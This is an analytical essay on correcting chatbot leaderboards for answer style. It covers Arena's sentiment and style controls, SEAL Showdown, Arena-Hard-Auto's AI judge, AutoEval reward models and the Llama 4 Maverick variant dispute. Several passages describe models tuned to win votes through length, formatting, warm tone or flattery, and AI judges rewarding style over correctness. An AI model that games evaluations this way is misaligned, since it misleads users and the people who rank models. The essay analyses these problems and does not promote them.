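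The tone coefficients are meaningful only relative to one another. Every answer has exactly one tone label, so if the left answer is neutral and the right one is very positive, the neutral feature is +1 and the very positive feature is −1. The five features therefore always sum to zero before standardisation. Votes can be used to estimate how much better a very positive answer does than a neutral one, but not whether neutral answers are penalised in absolute terms. The gap between the very positive and neutral coefficients is 0.088 when the equation includes only emojis and tone, and 0.054 when it includes all the features. More than a third of the apparent advantage of a very positive tone therefore came from the length and formatting that accompanied it.

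LMArena also published unadjusted win rates, which make tone look more important. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these figures don't account for other factors, including which models wrote the answers. If each label's difference had a standard deviation of 0.5 across votes, the coefficients would give a very positive answer only about a 53% chance of beating a neutral one. LMArena did not publish the standard deviations, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of the advantage of very positive answers over neutral ones has causes other than tone.

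Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, for instance with the prompt "Roast me", and preferring a chatbot that plays along. A single coefficient for tone would hide this effect, since the same harshness would lose votes on almost any other prompt.

Adding sentiment control lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LMArena planned to extend sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. It does not appear to have become part of the default ranking, since the changelog does not mention it and Arena's *How It Works* lists it under research, separately from style control.

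Leaving tone out of the default has some advantages. A program can count asterisks and hash signs exactly, but a language model labelling tone will sometimes misjudge it. Random labelling errors tend to shrink the coefficient for tone, which leaves part of tone's effect in the model scores. The labels also came from a model whose developer competes on the leaderboard. Someone who asks for encouragement may want a warm answer as much as a correct one, so correcting for tone can remove credit for part of what makes the answer good.

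### Search and direct chats

Arena launched its search leaderboard on 6 August 2025 and less than three weeks later made the ranking without style adjustment the default. It said that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat and that it would keep this default while it studied them, but it did not describe the difference. Length has a larger coefficient in search votes than in text votes, but that alone would not be a reason to drop the adjustment. A search answer may be longer because it reports more of what the model found, in which case adjusting for length would penalise thorough research. The changelog, which runs to late October 2026, records no return to the adjusted default.

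In May 2026, Arena added two terms unrelated to an answer's style. Since March it had been turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that the votes favoured the model on the left, and also favoured a model from the same developer as the earlier answers in the conversation.

Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the regression for text, vision, search and documents. In simplified form, the equation becomes

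P(left model wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Z · γ + δD + ωS)

where D is 1 for a vote that began in a direct chat and 0 otherwise. S records whether one of the models shares a developer with the earlier answers. It would naturally be +1 when only the left model does, −1 when only the right one does and 0 otherwise, although Arena has not spelled out the coding. The coefficient δ absorbs the advantage of the left-hand position, and ω the advantage of a shared developer. Arena has not published their values.

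The term for a shared developer probably affects the ranking more than the term for being on the left. If the site chooses sides at random, being on the left helps every model about equally often. But users choose which models to chat with, so models from popular developers would more often follow an answer from the same company. LMArena saw a similar effect in its 2025 data, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in later turns if the preceding answers came from other Gemini models. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

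### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI built its leaderboard around this kind of vote. People talk to a model of their choice in the company's chat app, which occasionally offers to compare the next answer with one from another model. They can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, they choose the left answer, the right one, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner. The regression includes a term for whether a model was the one the user was already talking to.

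Scale AI accepts only verified users, with one account each. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 32% of users were in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age was 31, and 65% of prompts were in English. About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, which the company presents as evidence that they are casual users rather than enthusiasts. But they are not typical of the public, since 89% had attended or were attending college. Most of their prompts were conversational, and only 12% involved coding.

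These voters strongly preferred longer answers. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If an answer's side of the screen made no difference, the remaining votes, about 13%, were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the votes that weren't ties. These raw rates include any tendency for better models to write longer answers.

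Showdown controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. It counts headings, bold phrases and list items together, so it cannot give them separate weights. Scale AI reports that users preferred answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load, but it does not publish the coefficients. Unlike Arena, it also keeps its votes private, to make the ranking harder to manipulate.

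The table gives the ranks of six models with no style control, with each control alone, and with all three together, as in the published ranking.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
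| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Style control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first. The length control caused the drop, because the Gemini models wrote the longest answers.

The result for o3 shows why the effect of a single control can mislead. OpenAI's API often returned o3's answers without Markdown, and Scale AI displayed them unchanged. Controlling for Markdown alone made up for this disadvantage and raised o3 from ninth to fifth. Controlling for loading time alone lowered it to eleventh, and controlling for length alone lowered it to tenth. With all three controls, o3 remained ninth. The Markdown coefficient may also have shrunk once the equation included length, as happened on Arena.

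Loading time is the most debatable of the three features. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that works on a problem for longer may also give a better answer, in which case the control removes credit it earned. This affects one of the report's main findings, that models with extended thinking do not consistently rank above the same models without it. Before style control, Claude Opus 4 ranked sixth both with and without thinking. After all three corrections, the version without thinking ranked third and the thinking version eighth. When Scale AI compared thinking and non-thinking Claude models directly, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, which were a small part of the total.

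### Arena-Hard-Auto and its judge

Arena-Hard-Auto contains 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. In the original version, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt, reasons about the two candidates, and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It sees each pair in both orders, which produces 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a score. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports 98.6% agreement with Arena's rankings at a cost of about $20 per model.

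Arena-Hard-Auto has added style control as an optional feature, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms (*Arena-Hard-Auto*). The calculation has the same form as Arena's, but the style coefficients describe the AI judge instead of human voters, so the correction is useful even if people have no bias.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) investigated what such a judge rewards, after noticing that Arena-Hard-Auto ranked a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4. They instructed the judge to rate the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as give an overall preference. They then compared the ratings across a set of models, most of them versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training.

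Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. The figure for style does not prove that style determined the verdicts, because each judge rated style and gave its overall preference in the same response, and may have rated an answer's style highly because it already preferred that answer. Models that are better in one respect also tend to be better in others, as the high correlation for correctness suggests. The low correlation for conciseness is more informative because it shows that the judges largely ignored a criterion they had been given.

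A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues took the highest-scoring model in their set, made one type of change at a time to all of its answers, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. They introduced factual errors by hand and used GPT-4o mini for the other edits, which they told it to make without changing any factual claim.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
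|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, irritating tone | 96% |

Compressing the answers lowered the score almost five times as much as making them wrong. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o mini failed to detect the errors, rather than detecting them and giving them little weight. The compressed answers may also have lost useful explanation even if they kept the facts. Either way, a developer who wanted a higher score would have gained more from longer answers than from more accurate ones.

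None of these edits changed layout alone, so the experiment supports controlling for length much more directly than controlling for lists or bold text. The matched pairs from Zhang and colleagues are better evidence for those controls. Arena-Hard-Auto's style control also has no term for tone, so it would not correct for the effect of tone, which is the largest in the table.

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.81 with Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks whose questions have reference answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. With eight models, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be chance. Some disagreement is also expected, because a model can know more facts without being more pleasant to talk to.

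For a larger test, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction-following and safety into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items with known answers. In the published version, they conclude that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with these measures. They also replaced Arena-Hard-Auto's carefully chosen prompts with questions from popular non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking hardly changed. If the judge had mainly assessed expertise, the ranking should have changed more.

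### AutoEval, a reward model that votes

In 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before people have had time to vote on it. Arena trains a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes and then uses it as a substitute for them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Arena takes a sample of real prompts from the site, together with the answers that visitors compared.
2. The new model answers each prompt, and its answer replaces one of the original two.
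3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability, which counts as a fractional vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with the human votes on other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way.

This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result as an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored every model released after that date. The AutoEval scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes, and most fell well within the human scores' margins of error. In a test with more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their true scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15 points.

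The reward model probably gives higher scores to the kind of formatting voters like, because its task is to predict their votes and Liu's analysis showed that length and layout help predict them. Arena reports that its reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models acting as judges. Some of that advantage could come from a closer match to how much formatting Arena's voters like.

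Whether style control removes this preference depends on how strong it is. Arena says AutoEval uses exactly the same ranking method as human votes, which for text should include the style terms. If the reward model's preference for length and Markdown is as strong as voters', the correction works as well as it does for people. But reward models often exaggerate mild preferences in their training data. The correction may then be too small, because the style coefficients come mostly from human votes, as the reward model supplies votes only on the new model.

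Suppose the length coefficient is 0.25 in human votes but 0.40 in the reward model's judgments. A new model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its opponents' would keep an undeserved advantage of 0.15, or about 26 rating points. A model with unusually short answers would lose points in the same way.

An error of that size is unlikely for typical models, because in Arena's tests it would have reversed the order of some models that were more than 15 points apart. The fractional votes also help, because they keep a slight preference from counting as a full win every time. The tests could still miss smaller errors, or a large error for a model that writes very differently from the ones tested.

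AutoEval also covers code and image generation, for which Arena's archive has no style-controlled rankings. For these, the later calculation would not remove any preference for presentation that the reward model had learned. For text, the calculation would still leave any learned preference that the four style features do not measure, such as one for an enthusiastic tone.

Arena has described how it trains the reward model and how closely the model's scores match human votes. In its account of AutoEval, Arena does not mention format bias, correcting for it during training, or results on matched pairs, and it does not give style coefficients for the reward model's own votes. Fitting the style equation to those votes alone and comparing the coefficients with the human ones would show whether the reward model exaggerates people's style preferences.

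## What a format-controlled score can and cannot show

A style-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if its answers matched its opponents' in length and Markdown. LMSYS introduced the adjustment as a way to separate a model's writing style from the content of its answers. But reading the adjusted score as a measure of substance requires four premises:

1. The features in the equation measure format and not content.
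2. Nothing outside the equation affects both the format of an answer and the vote.
3. One coefficient per feature fits every prompt and every model.
4. A reader's benefit from format should not count towards a model's score.

If all four conditions hold, the adjusted score measures substance. Each has exceptions, and the most serious are in the adjustment for length.

### What the features measure

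Bold text is the closest of Arena's four features to pure format, because adding it changes no words. Counts of headings and list items depend partly on content, since an answer that lists six causes of a war has two more items than one that lists four. Length depends most on content, because almost every extra fact, example or caveat adds tokens. Length also has by far the largest coefficient, so style control corrects most for the feature that has least to do with layout.

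### Good answers are often longer

Arena's equation has a strength term for every model, so the style coefficients are estimated almost entirely from variation within each model's own answers. Style control then uses those coefficients to compare models whose usual answers differ in length.

Using a regression to adjust scores for length would be safe if answer length varied at random, but a model tends to write more when it explains its reasoning and less when it refuses a request. Zilinskas and colleagues list correctness, refusals and prompt difficulty among the influences that such a regression leaves out. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

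Suppose voters don't care about length but like worked solutions because they can check them. A worked solution adds 0.25 to an answer's score in the equation, enough to win 56% of votes, and makes the answer one unit longer. A regression that includes length but not worked solutions will assign the whole 0.25 to length. Arena's published length coefficient is 0.249, so we can't tell from that number alone whether voters reward padding or explanation.

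Suppose two models always reach the same results, but only one shows its working. That model leads by 43 rating points, and style control removes the entire lead, so the model gets no credit for being more thorough.

The real length coefficient probably mixes both effects. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd raters scored long answers with major errors above short correct ones, so people sometimes reward length when they shouldn't. On Compar:IA, the French voting site, the correlation between a model's rating and how much formatting it uses is 0.60 before adjustment and 0.46 after it. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that the correlation could mean either that formatting sways voters or that stronger models organise their answers better.

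### When formatting is what helps the reader

The worked solution is a confounder because it affects both the length of an answer and the vote. Arena could in principle control for it by detecting worked solutions and adding a term for them. Numbered steps in a recipe raise a different problem, because the numbering itself helps the cook follow the recipe. More data cannot settle whether that help should count, so the leaderboard's operators have to decide. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

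The earlier example of recipes and opinions shows how this affects a ranking. A list adds 0.4 to an answer's score on recipe prompts and nothing on opinion prompts. Recipes are half of all prompts, so the fitted list coefficient is about 0.2. Three models write equally good content but use lists differently. The table shows each model's lead, in rating points, over the one that never uses lists.

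| When the model uses lists | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| For every answer | 34 | 0 |
| Only for recipes | 34 | 17 |

If the adjusted score measured only substance, all three models would get the same score. Instead, the selective model keeps half the credit for its helpful lists, while the model that uses lists everywhere loses all of it, although its recipes are just as easy to follow. Lists would distort Arena scores much less, because the list coefficient there is only 0.031. But the same arithmetic applies to length, where the coefficient is eight times as large.

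Some evidence suggests that visible structure helps people. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues improved how well people remembered and applied what they had learned. Those studies used teaching materials, and none had participants choose between two chatbot answers.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, treats presentation as part of a model's value to users. Using Arena votes, Caoui estimates that the value of the available models to an average user rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. More intelligent models account for 61% of the rise, and features such as tone, readability and formatting account for the rest. Caoui assumes that people benefit from whatever they vote for, which critics of heavily formatted answers dispute.

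Whether format should count also depends on who is reading the leaderboard. A company that feeds a model's answers into another program has no use for bold text, but someone looking for a chatbot to explain a tax form may care a great deal about layout.

### One coefficient for every prompt

The value of formatting varies with the prompt, as in the recipe example. Caoui models voters' tastes so that they can depend on the request, and finds that bold text, tables and structured lists help most when people want information or practical guidance. A concise Python script calls for a different layout from a detailed plan for a trip to Paris.

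On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the vote followed a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds after a longer conversation. Controlling for length and language reduced these figures to 15.8% and 3.1%, but the gap remained large. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen how each model handles follow-up questions, but the comparison can't establish this because users decide whether to continue the conversation.

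The effect of bold text also ranged from 15.0% for questions about education to 63.7% for politics and government, though the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise. Code blocks helped in coding tasks (13.1%) and hurt in writing tasks (−6.1%). Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with simple keyword rules they had not validated, so the task figures are only suggestive.

Length has a similar problem. Among shorter answers, an additional standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. Arena uses relative length differences, which should reduce this problem.

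A single average coefficient does little harm to the score of a model that formats every kind of answer the same way, as long as the site picks models without regard to the prompt. But it wrongly corrects the score of a model that adapts its layout to the request, as a good writer would.

### The randomised trials that LMSYS proposed

LMSYS never claimed to have isolated substance from style. In its 2024 post, it calls style control "a first step" and the analysis "observational", and proposes randomised trials of length and Markdown.

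In such a trial, the site could randomly choose whether to display an answer's bold text and headings. Formatted and plain answers would then be equally good on average, so any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Length would be harder to test, because shortening an answer requires removing or rewriting part of it. A trial would also not test the fourth premise, because if numbered steps won more votes, the result would include votes from readers whom the numbering had helped.

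Arena does not appear to have published a trial of this kind. In April 2025, LMArena still described its analysis of tone and emojis as observational. The copy of the 2024 post on Arena's current site still lists the trials as future work. None of Arena's research posts from November 2025 to October 2026 reports one.

Arena has used randomisation for another purpose in its Agent Arena, which Arena (2026) describes as a randomised controlled trial. Agent Arena randomly assigns a model to each session in which an AI agent works on a user's task, then measures outcomes such as whether the user marks the task as a success. So far it varies only the main model. Arena plans to include system prompts later, which would make it possible to test an instruction to write in plain prose, but Arena (2026) does not mention such a test.

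Causal methods have advanced further for reward models, which can score any number of rewritten answers. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite answers so that one attribute changes, estimates how much that attribute affects the reward, and corrects for other changes the rewriting introduces. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses similar rewrites as training data but treats them as approximations, because it is not feasible to produce a text that differs in exactly one respect. These methods estimate what reward models respond to, but they do not show how Arena's visitors would vote. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling on voting sites to randomly vary the formatting of identical content.

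### Is an imperfect correction better than none?

Defenders of style control can reply that a rough correction may still be more informative than an uncorrected score. One check is whether adjusted rankings agree better with tests that don't involve votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven capability benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlations for four of these benchmarks.

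| Benchmark | Models compared | Ordinary ranking | Formatting controlled | Length and language controlled as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. Each drop could be due to chance, so the adjustment may not have made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that it made the ranking a better guide to capability.

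This test also leaves out some of the largest changes in rank. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Neither model was among the 38 matched to the Epoch index. Benchmarks of science, maths and coding also measure only some of the qualities that make an everyday answer good.

A more modest defence is that the gap between a model's ordinary and adjusted scores shows how much its position depends on length and formatting, even if neither score is correct. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both, as Arena does for its text ranking.

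Measuring substance directly would avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, which has a weight of 25% by default. Its software extracts claims that can be checked on the web, estimates the probability that each is true, and compares the average probabilities for the two answers, so adding more claims does not by itself improve a model's result.

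Arena says that rewarding style is not wrong in itself. It worries mainly that a stylish answer may hide errors, and it presents the new ranking as a way to look for those errors instead of using style as a proxy. After checking about 130,000 text comparisons, it found only a weak positive correlation between models' accuracy and their popularity with voters. The method does not measure whether an answer is complete, well reasoned or useful, so it does only part of what people want an adjusted score to do.

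### Features that the equation leaves out

A developer who wants a higher adjusted score has reason to look for features that voters like but the equation does not count. Tone, humour and flattery are obvious candidates. A model could also begin each line with an emoji instead of a Markdown bullet, which a count of Markdown list items would miss. Operators can correct for a bias only after they notice it, as Arena did with votes from direct chats.

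The experiment by Huang and colleagues provides some evidence of what happens when developers train on votes. After three more days of training with feedback from the first round, eight of the ten agent-trained assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's version in style-controlled score, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Their benchmark results hardly changed, and gains in score were not clearly related to gains on benchmarks (correlation −0.19).

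The assistant with very short answers gained most. Its median answer length grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its adjusted gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35. Style control should already have removed the advantage of longer answers. The remaining gain may reflect useful content that the short answers lacked, or the shared length coefficient may have been too small for answers that short. Ten assistants are too few to separate these explanations, but the experiment does show that an adjusted score can rise a good deal while benchmark scores stay nearly the same.

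### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over tuning for Arena's voters began in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard and fifth with style control. But the version on Arena was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one Meta had released to the public.

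Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder, the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emojis. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena changed its policies and added the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

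| Version of Llama 4 Maverick | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Experimental, ordinary ranking | 2nd |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th |
| Public | 32nd |

These rankings do not show how much of the 30-place difference came from format. Style control moved the experimental version down three places, but this does not mean format explains a tenth of the gap, because the score difference between places varies and many models on the leaderboard had almost the same score. The two versions were also different models, so the tuning may have changed their accuracy, tone or helpfulness as well as their layout.

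Still, the experimental version ranked fifth after the correction. Length and Markdown, as Arena counts them, explain only a small part of the difference between the two versions, unless style control would also have raised the public version a long way. The rest could come from tone and emojis, from formatting that the four features measure badly, or from better answers. LMArena's sentiment control lowered the experimental version's rank further, which suggests that tone played some part. A better estimate would require adjusted scores for both versions over the same period and a randomised test of their formatting.

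### Choosing among private versions

Developers can also tune for voters by testing several versions on Arena and releasing the most popular. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release. They argue that Arena let a few large companies test many versions and withhold the disappointing scores. They acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models on Arena.

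Choosing the highest of many scores partly rewards luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 10 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also says that a graph suggesting gains of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores.

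The variants may also really differ in how much voters like them. New votes will not remove a preferred variant's advantage, because later voters have much the same tastes as earlier ones. Testing has worked as it should if the variant wins through better answers, but if it wins through a warmer tone or a layout that the equation doesn't capture, its style-controlled score will stay too high. Singh and colleagues do not establish how Meta's 27 variants differed, so the role of format in that case is unknown.

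According to The Decoder, Arena's operators welcome this kind of tuning, saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable defence of ranking models by preference, but it doesn't justify treating the adjusted ranking as a measure of substance.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether Arena's data helps developers tune their models. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result does not show a gain with Arena's voters. Some of the increase could also come from the judge's preference for long answers.

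The two sides disagree about the remedy. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few private variants at a time, such as three. LMArena said it would keep allowing multiple variants, but if a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, it planned to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The new votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the developer had selected the variant that best suited voters' tastes.

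Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asks instead for a note beside each leading model with the number of variants its developer tested and the other variants' scores. Readers could then see how much of a model's lead came from its developer choosing the version that voters liked best.
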